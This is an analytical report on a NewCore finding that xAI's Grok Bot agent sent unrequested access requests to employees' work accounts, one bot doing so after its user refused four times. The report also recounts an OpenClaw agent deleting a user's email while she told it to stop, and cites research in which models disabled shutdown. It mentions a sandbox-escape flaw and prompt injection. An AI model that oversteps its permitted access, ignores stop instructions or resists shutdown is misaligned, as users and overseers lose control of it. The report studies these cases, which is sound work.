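# Grok Bot kept requesting access to a user's work accounts after being told four times to stop

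## Grok Bot, its connected apps and the gateway that recorded its requests

Grok Bot is an AI agent for office work from xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. As an agent, it can act through software tools as well as produce text. For example, it can search a mailbox, update a sales database, file a bug report or process an invoice. In November 2026 the security company NewCore reported that a Grok Bot agent kept trying to read an employee's work accounts after the employee had told it four times to stop acting on its own initiative. Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), an AI-written French summary of Ars Technica's coverage, outlines the case. Grok Bot could do this because it can start work without being asked and uses its user's own logins.

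Grok Bot's maker goes by several names. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to ClickUp's *Grok Updates and Changelog*. The launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), uses the name SpaceXAI, and by November journalists were writing SpaceXSI, as in Dent's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (2026), a news story about a different Grok product. All three names refer to the same business, which this report calls xAI, its oldest name. Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX was still in the process of acquiring in the summer of 2026, was developing Grok Bot in the weeks before the launch, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. This is why Grok Bot runs in Cursor's cloud, companies manage it from Cursor's dashboard, and much of its documentation is on Cursor's website.

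xAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026, for subscribers to three of the dearer plans: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Cursor Ultra cost $200 a month and the Teams plan $120 a seat, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's website. Access widened ten days later, and the product left beta with version 1.0 in November, as Copes, in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, an independent guide, recounts. It now comes with most paid Cursor and Grok subscriptions. xAI claimed thousands of customer organisations within weeks of the launch, with the heaviest use outside engineering, so a good many of the accounts within the agent's reach are presumably ordinary work accounts.

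In October, Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot would also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the media generators Midjourney and Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Customers cannot choose the model; Cursor does, and the mix can change over time. NewCore therefore observed the behaviour of a product, and the name "Grok" is not enough to attribute it to one model.

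Grok Bot does its work on a computer in the cloud. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, the guide for administrators and security reviewers, describes one persistent virtual machine per user, which all of that user's bots share. The app on the user's laptop or phone is only a window onto it, for chatting, reviewing work and giving approvals. Le Fil IA places the agents in the NewCore case on the employees' laptops, but on Cursor's description only the app was there. Closing the lid closes the window and leaves the agent running. (A bot can also run commands on the user's own machine, but that is a separate capability, and by default it needs approval for each command.)

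### What connecting an app gives the agent

A connected app is an account, such as email or Slack, that the user has signed in to so that the agent can act there with the user's permissions. According to Cursor's help page *Connect plugins*, the user clicks "Connect apps" in the sidebar, picks a service such as Gmail, and finishes logging in on Google's own page in the browser. The plugin then appears in a list of installed plugins.

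The login produces a token, a digital key that stands in for the password. Cursor keeps these tokens on its own servers. When the agent needs something from Gmail, it calls a named operation and Cursor's servers make the call with the token, so the agent never receives the token. This protects the token against theft but does little to limit how often the agent uses it, because the agent can normally call Gmail again without a new login.

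A connection gives the agent broad powers. With Gmail connected, it can search and read mail, draft and send it, and apply labels. With Google Calendar, it can read every calendar the user can see, create and update events, and answer invitations. In Slack, it posts under the user's own name in any channel where the user may post. A plugin can do only what the user's account could already do, but some employees have extensive access. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* mentions customer records, email, support tools and internal applications among the things such an agent may inherit. Connections apply to every bot on the account, so a user who connects Gmail for one bot connects it for all of them.

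Cursor presents this arrangement as a security feature. A bot has no identity or credentials of its own (apart from some connectors that a team manages centrally), so a company has no extra machine accounts to look after, and every action can be traced to a named employee. But that employee may not have asked for the action, and a colleague who reads a Slack message from the bot sees the employee's name on it.

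### Turns, and what can start one

A language model runs only when something calls it. Each unit of activity is a turn, a cycle in which the agent reads its context, decides what to do and may call tools. Context is the text the model works from, such as the recent conversation, stored notes about the user and the results of earlier calls. A turn may involve a dozen tool calls or none. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), which relays the findings of NewCore's researcher Ido Hoorvitch, defines a turn in much the same way and adds that the tool calls use the user's credentials and identity.

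The familiar way to start a turn is to send a message. For example, the user asks what is scheduled for tomorrow, and the agent calls the calendar, reads the result and answers. According to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, the chat transcript shows tool activity and approval requests alongside messages, so the user can follow along.

A routine can also start a turn. It is a standing job that the user sets up with an instruction and a condition for running it, which may be a time ("every weekday at 8:00 AM") or an event, such as a new Slack message, a GitHub event or an incoming email. According to xAI's guide *Skills and routines*, last updated on 19 November 2026, the user asks for the routine in chat, and it then appears in a list where the user can read its instruction, pause it or delete it. Routines run in the cloud while the laptop is closed, so nobody needs to be present when one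 starts.

xAI's servers can also start a turn themselves, with no message from the user and no routine behind it. This is a background turn, and Ubergizmo reports that the agent can call connected apps during one. It is the kind of turn at issue in the NewCore case. (Bots can message one another, and such a message may set off work too. But the sending bot must have been in a turn of its own at the time, so the chain leads back to a person, a routine or the platform.)

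The word "check-in" can refer to either a routine or a background turn. A check-in is a look at the user's apps for anything that needs attention. The bot may offer to schedule one every morning, which becomes a routine if the user accepts. The platform may also run a check-in by itself, as a background turn. The agent might open the calendar and skim the inbox in both cases, but the user helps set up only the routine. Declining every check-in the bot offers and deleting every routine therefore doesn't stop background turns.

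### Reading data and changing it

Some tool calls only read data, for instance by searching mail, listing calendar events or fetching the messages in a channel. Others change something, such as by sending an email, moving a meeting or deleting a file. Ubergizmo reports that Grok Bot asks for permission before it writes data or modifies anything in an app.

A permission request appears as a card in the conversation, showing the proposed operation and its inputs. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, "Allow once" lets that action go ahead, "Always allow" can save a rule for similar actions, and "Deny" blocks it. A feature called Auto Review largely determines whether a card appears. It uses a separate AI model to check the agent's tool calls before they run and allow each one, hold it for approval or refuse it. If the work began without the user, for example in a routine, an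 unanswered card expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run.

xAI's examples of actions that should require approval all involve making changes: sending, publishing, purchasing, deleting, altering permissions or production systems, and accepting legal terms. It advises new users to start with read-only tasks. This is a sensible way to prevent damage to the account, since a search leaves the mailbox intact but a bad deletion may be permanent.

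But reading can also do harm. Once the agent has fetched a confidential email, the text is in the model's context and has passed through the servers of Cursor and of whichever company supplies the model, and the user can't undo this by refusing access later. Cursor also warns of prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to steer it, so a hostile email can do harm just because the agent opened it. An approval system built around changes protects a user fairly well against the agent sending an unwanted email, but much less against it reading the inbox when the user doesn't want it to.

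### NewCore and its gateway

NewCore works in identity security, which means controlling who can log in to what inside a company. It launched publicly in June 2026 with $66 million in funding, according to Digital IT News' *Human Identity Rebuilt for Agentic Era*, and has more than 50 employees in Tel Aviv and San Francisco. One of its founders previously built the cloud-security firm Dome9, which Check Point acquired in 2018. NewCore stands to gain from alarming findings about agents because it sells a remedy for them, so its account of Grok Bot deserves the same caution as any vendor's research.

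NewCore sells a platform that keeps an agent's identity separate from the employee's, so that a company can tell their requests apart. Cursor instead has the bot act as the employee. NewCore's founder told SiliconANGLE that most existing identity systems assume a human at the keyboard, and that their login protocols and session tokens were never meant for agents. NewCore's platform gives each agent its own permissions and off switch, and employees can grant, review and revoke access in a mobile app, according to an article that MEXC carried.

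A gateway is software that sits between an agent and its connected apps, records each request and can hold it until a person approves it. This kind of gateway handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard under which an app publishes a list of tools, such as "search mail" and "list events", and an agent calls them by name. Because every app uses the same format, the agent can call the gateway as if it were the app, and the gateway can pass the calls on to the real app.

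Setting this up takes no changes to the agent. Quentn, a marketing-software company, tells its customers in *Connect to Grok Bot* to type the web address of its MCP server into the chat, confirm the address and sign in. The bot can then use Quentn's tools. The address can also be a gateway's. Okta, an identity company, sells a comparable product and describes the same arrangement in *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*. The customer points the agent at the gateway, and every tool call then passes through the customer's own access rules.

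For example, to check tomorrow's calendar during a turn, Grok Bot issues a call that names the tool and the dates. NewCore's gateway records the call and holds it. The account owner gets an alert and has three minutes to approve. If the owner approves, the gateway forwards the call, the calendar returns the events, and the agent reads them. If the three minutes pass without approval, the request expires and the agent gets no calendar data.

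Grok Bot's own approval cards follow a similar pattern, with a longer wait. Grok Bot asks its user before making changes, while the gateway in NewCore's set-up also held calls that would only have read something. Without the gateway, a read that Auto Review let through would have gone straight to the app.

An entry in the gateway's log is thus evidence of an access request, an attempt by the agent to read data in a connected app. Whether any data came back depends on whether the owner approved the request within three minutes. The log also covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. If the same employee had also connected Gmail with Grok Bot's built-in plugin, those calls would have gone from Cursor's servers to Google, and NewCore would have had no record of them.

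## What happened: four instructions, one reply and new requests the next morning

NewCore published its findings on Tuesday 17 November 2026, and Ars Technica and The Next Web covered them that day. According to Ubergizmo, NewCore had reported the behaviour to Grok Bot's support team on 4 November, when the product was still in beta or had just left it.

Over five days, NewCore's gateway recorded 31 access requests from two bots. Each bot belonged to a different NewCore employee, according to *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. All 31 were attempts to read data from the employees' calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, where programmers keep their code. Some reports add the note-taking app Notion. Le Fil IA reports that neither employee had asked for any of this. Some requests came late at night while the employee was asleep,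 and some while the laptop was closed, which is possible because the bots run in the cloud.

If the two bots were equally active, each made about three requests a day. But a bot that tries four apps in one turn makes at least four requests, so about eight turns could account for all 31. The gateway may also have raised or lowered the count. It returned no data, and a bot that gets nothing back may try again. But a successful search usually leads to more calls, for example to open the messages it found, and these bots never reached that step.

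### The bot whose owner said no

One of the two employees had told the bot no four times. Le Fil IA gives the bot's reply in French, which translates roughly as "I won't set it up, and I'll stop suggesting recurring check-ins."

The next morning, about 15 hours after its reply, the bot sent new access requests to every app the employee had ever connected. A bot finishing a leftover job would probably have opened only the apps that job needed. Trying all of them looks more like a check-in run by the platform, which is a general check for anything new.

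The calendar dates are harder to establish. When an employee later asked about possible access, the bot claimed to have been idle during the night from Thursday to Friday. The last Thursday night before NewCore's report to support was 29–30 October. If NewCore reported the matter promptly, that is probably the right night, but an earlier week is also possible.

### Four orders or four refusals

Published accounts differ on what the employee said. In Le Fil IA's summary of the Ars Technica report, the employee ordered the bot four times to stop doing anything on its own initiative. In reports that draw on The Next Web, the bot offered four times to take on recurring tasks, and the employee turned it down each time.

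Other coverage doesn't settle which version is correct. Ubergizmo, which cites NewCore's post, describes an agent that ignores "user commands to stop", which is closer to the first version. Kahan (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, a Hebrew news story on the Israeli site ynet, describes agents that tried to reach email and calendars after users had refused, which is closer to the second.

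The bot replied "I won't set it up" and said it would stop suggesting check-ins, so it had almost certainly offered to schedule at least one, a detail that Le Fil IA leaves out. The employee could still have been giving an order, since someone tired of such offers might well answer, "No, and don't do anything unless I ask." The four orders and the four refusals are probably the same four messages, which one reporter took as general instructions and another as answers to particular offers.

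The difference affects how serious the bot's conduct was. If the employee told it to stop acting on its own, the requests the next morning went directly against an instruction. If the employee only declined some scheduled tasks, the requests were uninvited but broke no instruction. The employee said no four times in both versions, but the versions differ on how much those refusals covered. The employee's exact words would resolve this better than any paraphrase.

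It is also unclear whether the second employee told the other bot to stop. Le Fil IA says in general terms that the agents carried on after an instruction to stop, but it gives details about only one employee. The evidence that Grok Bot ignored its user therefore comes mainly from one bot and one series of messages. There is more evidence that it made uninvited requests, with 31 log entries across two bots.

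### No data was read

Nobody approved any of the 31 requests within the gateway's three-minute limit, so they all expired and neither bot received any emails, calendar entries, Slack messages or code.

Some headlines suggest otherwise, such as the one on Developpez.com, which says the bots accessed data stored in employees' calendars, emails, Slack and GitHub accounts. Kahan's subheading correctly says they tried to. The bots did have working connections to these accounts, which may explain the word "access" in the headlines.

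The gateway stopped the requests by holding them, and the bots did nothing to prevent the access. Le Fil IA writes that the unauthorised access would have succeeded without the employees knowing if NewCore had not kept logs, but a gateway that only kept logs would have let the bots read everything.

Grok Bot's own approval system apparently didn't stop any of these requests. The gateway received 31 calls that neither employee had asked for, and a call waiting on an unanswered approval card would never have reached it. That holds whether the card lasts 30 minutes, the limit xAI's *Use Grok Bot* gives for background work, or about ten minutes, the limit in xAI's other guide. Grok Bot would probably have read the data of a customer with the same settings and no gateway.

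### How far the evidence goes

Two bots show that Grok Bot can behave this way, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does. Both belonged to staff of one small company, and people who work in identity security may connect different apps, choose different settings and test their tools harder than most customers do. Three requests a day may therefore not be a typical rate.

A gateway log is good evidence that a request took place and when, but weaker evidence of what caused it. It records a call to the calendar at a certain hour, but not whether the user had just typed a message, because that conversation takes place in Grok Bot's app. A closed laptop doesn't rule out a message, because the app also runs on phones. The claim that nobody asked for the requests therefore depends on the employees' word and their chat histories as well as the log.

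A forgotten routine could also produce requests in the middle of the night. The employees could have checked for one, because Grok Bot lists each user's routines. For the employee who said no, the bot's reply is also evidence against this explanation, because the bot promised not to set up what would have been a routine. That employee could still have set up a different routine earlier.

An intruder is another plausible explanation. Kahan reports that Profero, another Israeli security company, found a serious flaw in Grok Bot that could let an attacker use a single malicious instruction to break out of the bot's isolated workspace and take over the server. From there the attacker could reach connected services such as email and calendars. Profero reported the flaw on 24 August, and it was still unfixed more than 75 days later, so it was present when NewCore's employees were using their bots.

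But the platform itself is a much better explanation for the requests. According to Ubergizmo, NewCore's researcher Ido Hoorvitch attributes them to the product's design, not to a vulnerability. xAI's documentation and a changelog briefly mention automatic check-ins and background wakes. Eight days after NewCore's report, an update let team administrators turn off the check-ins that bots run by themselves, which is strong evidence that bots were already running them.

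xAI's own material confirms only part of NewCore's account. It shows that the platform runs check-ins, but Ubergizmo notes that the documentation doesn't mention these accessing connected apps. The evidence for that, and for the conversation with the employee, comes from NewCore, which sells the gateway that caught the requests, employs the two people whose bots made them and keeps the records. This doesn't make the account false, and inventing it would have been risky because xAI or Cursor could presumably check the servers the calls came from. xAI's representatives did not respond to requests for comment, so they have neither disputed nor confirmed the account.

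Grok Bot also changes quickly. Profero counted more than 240 version updates after its August report, or about three a day. The software may well have changed several times during NewCore's five days. By 17 November, customers were almost certainly running a later version than the one NewCore observed.

Other people can easily repeat the test. A researcher could connect a few dummy accounts to Grok Bot through another company's gateway, leave the default settings on, delete every routine, send no messages for five days and see whether any requests arrive. This would show whether NewCore's result holds elsewhere. To test whether the bot obeys when told to stop acting on its own, the researcher would need to give it that instruction, record the exact wording, and count the requests before and after.

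## What the user asked for and what the agent agreed to

The bot promised not to set up the check-in and to stop suggesting recurring ones. Neither promise covers opening the employee's email, calendar, Slack or GitHub. Le Fil IA's French version is a poor basis for arguments about exact wording, but the two promises are clear enough to compare with what the employee may have wanted.

### Four meanings of "no"

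The scope of an instruction is the set of actions it forbids or permits. A short refusal often leaves the scope unclear. If a bot offers to check someone's apps every morning and the person says no, that "no" could have at least four meanings.

| What the user may have meant | What would comply | Did the reply promise it? | Did the next morning's requests break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not schedule this check-in | The bot creates no routine for it | Yes | No, unless the bot had created the routine anyway |
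| Stop offering check-ins | The bot makes no more suggestions of this kind | Yes, for recurring check-ins | No, because an access request is not an offer |
| Do not read my accounts unless I ask | The bot sends access requests only for work the user has asked for | No | Yes |
| Do not run at all unless I message you | No background turns and no routines | No | Yes, if a background turn produced them |

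An agent can respect either of the last two meanings and break the other, even though they seem similar. If the user asks for help with the wording of a toast and the bot also searches the inbox, the user's message allowed the bot to run, but nobody asked it to read any email. If xAI's servers start a background turn in which the bot only tidies its own notes, it has run without a message but has left the accounts alone.

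A user who has set up a weekday calendar summary can forbid uninvited reading and keep the summary, because they asked for it when they created the routine. If they forbid the bot from running at all without a message, they lose the summary too.

### How the bot could keep its word and still open the apps

Suppose the employee had turned down a check-in at nine every weekday, and the bot then created no routine and made no further offers. It would have kept both of its commitments even if, the next morning, xAI's servers started a background turn and the model called each connected app to look for anything new.

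This is probably close to what happened. The employee would have had little reason to suspect it, since a background check-in leaves no record in the chat, according to Ubergizmo.

xAI could argue that the employee had already accepted such activity. According to Ubergizmo, Grok Bot displays a short message during setup, which states that the bot keeps working while the user is away and interacts with connected apps. On this argument, background work was part of the product from the start, and turning down one extra check-in did not withdraw permission for the rest.

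That seems a weak form of permission. The message scrolls off the screen quickly, and the user doesn't have to agree to anything. It also leaves out that the system will start turns by itself and use outside apps in them. Many people would take "keeps working while you are away" to mean that the bot will finish a job they have given it. Even a clear notice at setup shouldn't outweigh a later instruction from the same user.

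### Was the bot's interpretation too narrow?

If the employee gave the bot a general order to stop acting on its own initiative, the bot agreed to less than it was asked, because its reply covered only scheduling and suggestions. Similarly, if a manager says "stop making decisions without me" and an assistant answers, "All right, I won't book that venue, and I'll stop proposing venues," the manager still doesn't know whether the assistant will go on signing contracts.

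xAI's servers start background turns, but the user deals with a single product and can't tell which component began the work. To the user, anything nobody asked for is therefore the product's own initiative, including a background turn. If the bot could control only part of this work, it should have agreed to that part and said what it could not promise.

The case is harder if the employee only turned down four offers of scheduled check-ins. A user can see a scheduled check-in and delete it, while an unscheduled one involves the same reading with less notice. An employee who refused scheduled check-ins would presumably not want unscheduled ones either. Four refusals also suggest that the employee objected to more than the schedule.

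On the other hand, people turn down recurring check-ins for reasons unrelated to access. A daily check-in usually means a daily message, and the employee may want fewer messages. They might still be happy for the bot to monitor the inbox and message them only when something is urgent. Similarly, a customer who cancels a bank's daily balance alert isn't asking the bank to stop looking for fraud.

Both interpretations are reasonable, and the four refusals alone don't settle which one the user had in mind. Wrongly assuming that the user objects only to messages is the much worse mistake, because the bot then reads private correspondence against the user's wishes, and that can't be undone. If it wrongly assumes that the user objects to all uninvited reading, the user misses a useful reminder and can ask for it later. A bot in doubt should therefore leave the accounts alone, or ask. Here it could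 have settled the matter by asking, "Do you also want me to stop looking at your apps when you haven't asked?"

### Why the reply sounds like full agreement

Most people who received this reply would probably think the matter was closed. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how such impressions arise. It argues that people in a conversation normally assume the other side is cooperating, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the situation requires. Listeners use this assumption to infer things the speaker has not literally said, which Grice called conversational implicatures.

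In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open, or at least may be. The passer-by hasn't said so, but it would be pointless to mention a garage he knew was closed. If he did know it was closed, he misled the driver without saying anything false.

The bot's reply works in much the same way:

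1. The employee objects to something the bot does or proposes to do.
2. The bot answers with a commitment to stop.
3. The employee assumes that the answer deals with the objection and leaves out nothing important.
4. Continued reading of the employee's accounts would be important, and the bot hasn't mentioned it.
5. The employee concludes that there will be no such reading.

Grice also gave a test for implicatures, which is whether a speaker can cancel them without self-contradiction. The bot could have added, "but I may still look at your apps from time to time," without contradicting itself, so it had implied a promise to leave the apps alone but not stated one.

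The same theory can seem to imply the opposite. If a parent says "clean the kitchen" and a teenager answers "I'll do the plates", the parent hears a partial refusal, because a cooperative speaker who meant to do everything would have said so. Why doesn't the bot's partial promise come across as a partial refusal too?

The likely reason is that the parent knows about the floor. People notice an omission only if they know what the speaker could have included. An employee who has never heard of background turns will think that check-ins happen only when somebody schedules them, so "no schedule" means "no check-ins" and the reply seems complete to them. Someone who knew how the platform worked would have noticed the gap at once.

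xAI encourages users to treat the bot as a conversational partner. Its launch post tells them to message bots "like a colleague" and adds that the bots remember conversations and learn how the user likes things done. A colleague who had heard "no" four times would be expected to grasp the general point.

The agent could have done all this without intending to deceive. The recent conversation was probably about an offer to schedule something, and a language model continuing that conversation will naturally reply about the offer. The employee ends up with the same false belief whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

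### What developers ask of their agents

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, include a section on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. Before an agent does extended work alone, it and the user should agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The scope also needs a time limit or similar boundary, after which the agent stops unless the user renews the scope.

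Grok Bot's background check-ins would do badly by this standard, even if the employee was only turning down four offers. The *Model Spec* bases the standard on what the user has agreed to, so the agent needs permission, not just the absence of a ban. Only the setup message could count as permission, and it specifies neither the kinds of reading involved nor an end date.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should avoid high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for have prohibited "or would prohibit if asked". This rule works well when a user's "no" is vague, because the agent has to consider how the user would answer a direct question. Someone who had refused four scheduled checks would quite likely refuse a secret one as well.

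The term "high-stakes" limits the rule, though. Searching confidential email or unreleased code might qualify, but checking tomorrow's meetings hardly would. The constitution's passages on honesty apply more directly to the reply, since they prohibit Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements. Nothing indicates that Grok Bot did this deliberately, and Claude may not have been involved at all.

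xAI's closest equivalent is less specific. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 addresses loss of control partly through honesty. xAI set itself the limit that a model should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Such a test catches outright lies. It would not catch a promise that is true as far as it goes and leaves out the part the user cares about.

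xAI's writing about Grok Bot is mostly about giving the agent more independence. In *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), xAI says it aims to build an agent that outlasts any one session and "can carry responsibility on its own". The post presents the agent's ability to start work without a prompt as a feature.

xAI's user guide is more cautious. *Skills and routines* advises users to begin with a one-time task, make it reliable, save the method as a reusable set of instructions, and only then automate it. Those saved instructions should include safety boundaries, and the guide's sample request tells the bot to record which source systems the job uses. This is sensible advice, and a user who follows it will know what the bot reads and why. The platform's own check-ins skip all of these steps, because the user has neither tried the task nor written its limits.

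### How models handle vague and negative instructions

Language models are unreliable at filling in what an instruction leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would meet requirements that a prompt didn't mention. The models guessed them correctly 41.1% of the time. Prompts with gaps were also twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Grok Bot's software and mix of models keep changing, so a bot that correctly takes a bare "no" to cover reading this week might not do so next week.

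Models perform worse when an instruction is spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Across more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. The models tended to settle on an interpretation early and then failed to recover when later messages showed it was wrong.

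Something similar could have happened with the four refusals. If the bot took the first "no" to be about a schedule, it may have understood the next three the same way. But the experiments measured how well models produced code, summaries and other output, and models may respond differently when told not to do something.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents do better when they can ask for missing information. They removed details from descriptions of software bugs and let some of the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing facts. Asking improved performance by up to 74% over agents that had to work without answers. However, the models had trouble telling vague descriptions from complete ones and often misjudged when to ask, so users who want an agent to ask questions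 should request it.

Clear wording isn't always enough either. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had models work on simple maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to interfere. The highest rate of interference in any condition was 97%. Rates varied considerably with how clearly and strongly the researchers phrased the instruction, which suggests that wording is worth some effort.

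NewCore's evidence contains no sign of this kind of sabotage, and a misunderstanding about scope is a simpler explanation for the bot's reply. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact rates probably don't apply to the models in Grok Bot.

### A clearer instruction

A user who wants to end uninvited reading should name the forbidden actions, the apps, the duration and any exceptions, and should do it in a single message. For example:

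> Do not search, open or read anything in my email, calendar, Slack, GitHub or any other connected app unless I ask you to in a message. This rule includes checks that start automatically, and it applies until I tell you in writing that it has ended. The only exception is my routine "Morning agenda", which may read that day's calendar events. Before doing anything else, tell me in your own words what you may no longer do, in which apps, until when and with what exceptions. If you cannot guarantee any part of this, tell me which part.

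The instruction uses the words "search, open or read" because Grok Bot already asks before it changes anything, so reading is what needs a rule. Naming the four apps makes the instruction concrete, and "any other connected app" covers services the user has forgotten connecting. The sentence about automatic checks covers background turns, a term the user may not know. The instruction includes a duration because the bot might otherwise apply it to only one conversation. A user with no routines can delete the exception, and one who wants no activity at all can replace the first sentence with "Do not start any work unless I have just sent you a message."

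Keeping the message short also helps. *AgentIF* (Qi, Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, with about 12 constraints in each. The best model satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

Asking the bot to restate the instruction lets the user spot a narrow interpretation while they can still correct it. If the bot had replied to this message by promising not to set up or suggest check-ins, the employee would have seen immediately that the promise left out the apps, the reading and the duration. A good restatement would be something like: "I won't search or read your email, calendar, Slack, GitHub or other apps unless you ask, until you cancel this. 'Morning agenda' can still read today's events."

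The last sentence of the instruction, about automatic checks, matters most for Grok Bot. A restatement shows how the model has understood the user, but the model may not control the servers that start its background turns. Ubergizmo reports that users could not stop the automatic check-ins through the chat, so an honest reply would have admitted that the bot could not guarantee this part of the instruction.

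## Why an instruction in the chat did not stop background activity

The employee typed each "no" into a chat with the bot, but xAI's servers control when the bot runs. An explanation therefore has to cover both why a turn began the next morning and why the model then requested data.

### A background turn, step by step

NewCore's findings and the companies' documentation outline most of what happens in a background turn. The main gap is what the model reads before it acts.

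1. **The server starts the turn.** Both sides confirm this. xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, a help page last updated on 12 November 2026, tells users that their primary bot, the one that serves as their main contact, "checks in with you on its own". Cursor's *grok bot* even uses the term "background turn". Neither page explains what sets the turn off. A timer is the likeliest trigger.
2. **The server assembles the context.** NewCore reports that the agent processes context, and xAI describes what a bot's memory contains. Neither has published what goes into a background turn in particular. It presumably includes a prompt from the platform, since the user hasn't sent one.
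3. **The model decides what to do.** It can call a tool, write to the user or end the turn. NewCore reports that a decision takes place, but the model's reasons are a matter of inference.
4. **The agent calls a tool with the user's credentials.** NewCore's log shows the calls arriving. xAI's documentation confirms that bots use connected apps in this way, though not that they do so during check-ins.
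5. **The turn ends and the chat shows nothing.** This comes from NewCore alone, by way of Ubergizmo. Routines are different, because xAI designed the transcript to show which ones ran.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a similar feature whose workings are public. By default, its "heartbeat" starts a turn every 30 minutes. The software sends the model a standard prompt instructing it to read a checklist, if there is one, and not to repeat tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed code that the software discards, so the user sees nothing.

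Grok Bot may work differently, but the heartbeat shows how an agent can run for hours without anything appearing in the chat, and how a platform's prompt can direct the model away from the conversation. The line about old tasks is meant to prevent repeated work, but it could also lead a model to disregard what the user said yesterday.

### Why the turn started

A timer is ordinary software that tracks time. It doesn't read the chat, so a user saying "no" four times has no more effect on it than saying "no" once.

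The user's message reaches only the model, and the model can affect the timer only if it has a tool that controls it. Grok Bot can create routines, so "I won't set it up" was a promise it could keep. But it almost certainly had no tool for switching off the platform's check-ins, because no setting for that existed when NewCore complained.

xAI does offer a way to stop a bot by message. According to xAI's messaging guide, a direct message takes priority over background work and can redirect the current turn, and "Stop now" is the message to send when work should end immediately. This works on a turn in progress. If an employee sends "Stop now" at four in the afternoon and no turn is running, the message has nothing to interrupt, and the server can still start a new turn the next morning.

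To stop a background turn this way, the user has to notice it while it is running. The app animates the bot's avatar while it works and shows the current action when the user hovers over it, but a user who is asleep won't see either sign.

The same messaging guide covers bots that keep messaging one another. Its advice is to open the chat of a bot that "keeps starting new work" and ask it to stop. That is reasonable when the bot's own decisions are creating the work, but asking the bot can't be expected to stop a timer.

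None of this explains why the bot tried to open the employee's email, because a background turn doesn't have to include any tool calls. The model could have followed the employee's refusals and ended the turn without trying to access the accounts. An instruction in the chat can therefore prevent the bot from reading the email even when it can't prevent the turn, provided the model receives and applies it.

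### Was the instruction missing from the context?

The simplest explanation is that the model never received the refusals. According to a forum reply to Steven_Hertz in *Grok Bots as always-on workers vs topic threads*, each Grok Bot has one continuous conversation instead of separate short threads. After some weeks, such a conversation is too long to send to the model in full every time. xAI therefore has the bot save preferences, facts and summaries so it can keep its role "without replaying every prior message". Anything the bot didn't save may not reach the model.

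The bot selects what to save. xAI advises users to tell the bot to remember any rule they want to last, and to use ordinary messages for instructions about a single task. An employee who answers "no" to an offer has written an ordinary message and would have no reason to add "remember this".

The chat's length alone does not explain the new requests well, because they came only about 15 hours after the bot's reply, and much of that time was night. The refusals would probably still have been near the end of the chat the next morning.

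But a background turn might not start with the same text as a chat. xAI has to run these turns for every customer, even when there is nothing to do, and a shorter context costs less. The developers may therefore have decided to load only the bot's memory and a short prompt. Then the bot could discuss the user's refusals in the chat but have no record of them during a check-in.

If the instruction was missing, the bot should have kept making requests at the same rate, as though the employee had never told it to stop, and clearer wording in the chat would have made no difference. The known facts fit this. The bot tried every connected app, as a bot with no restrictions might, and the second employee's bot, which may never have been told to stop, behaved in much the same way. But requests the next morning would also be expected under the other explanations, so these facts are only slight evidence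 that the instruction was missing.

### The OpenClaw email deletion

In a widely reported case from February 2026, an agent lost an instruction, according to its user. The agent, OpenClaw, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the safety and alignment director at Meta's superintelligence lab, while she was telling it to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that the episode "hardly inspires confidence in the road ahead".

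Yue explained the cause in posts on X. She had tried the agent for some weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her approval. She then gave it her real inbox with the same rule. That inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces older parts of its history with a summary because the model can take in only so much text at once. According to Yue, the agent lost her original instruction during compaction and began deleting. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it didn't, so she ran to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

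Her explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had broken it. That isn't strong evidence against her explanation, because the agent could have found the rule again by then or just agreed with an angry user. Even if compaction explains the lost rule, it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

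The Grok Bot case differs in ways that make compaction a less likely cause:

- Yue had given her agent a job, and the rule disappeared partway through it. Grok Bot's requests came in new turns that nobody had asked for.
- A flood of email filled up OpenClaw's context. NewCore's gateway returned no data, so the requests it held could not have pushed the employee's refusals out in the same way.
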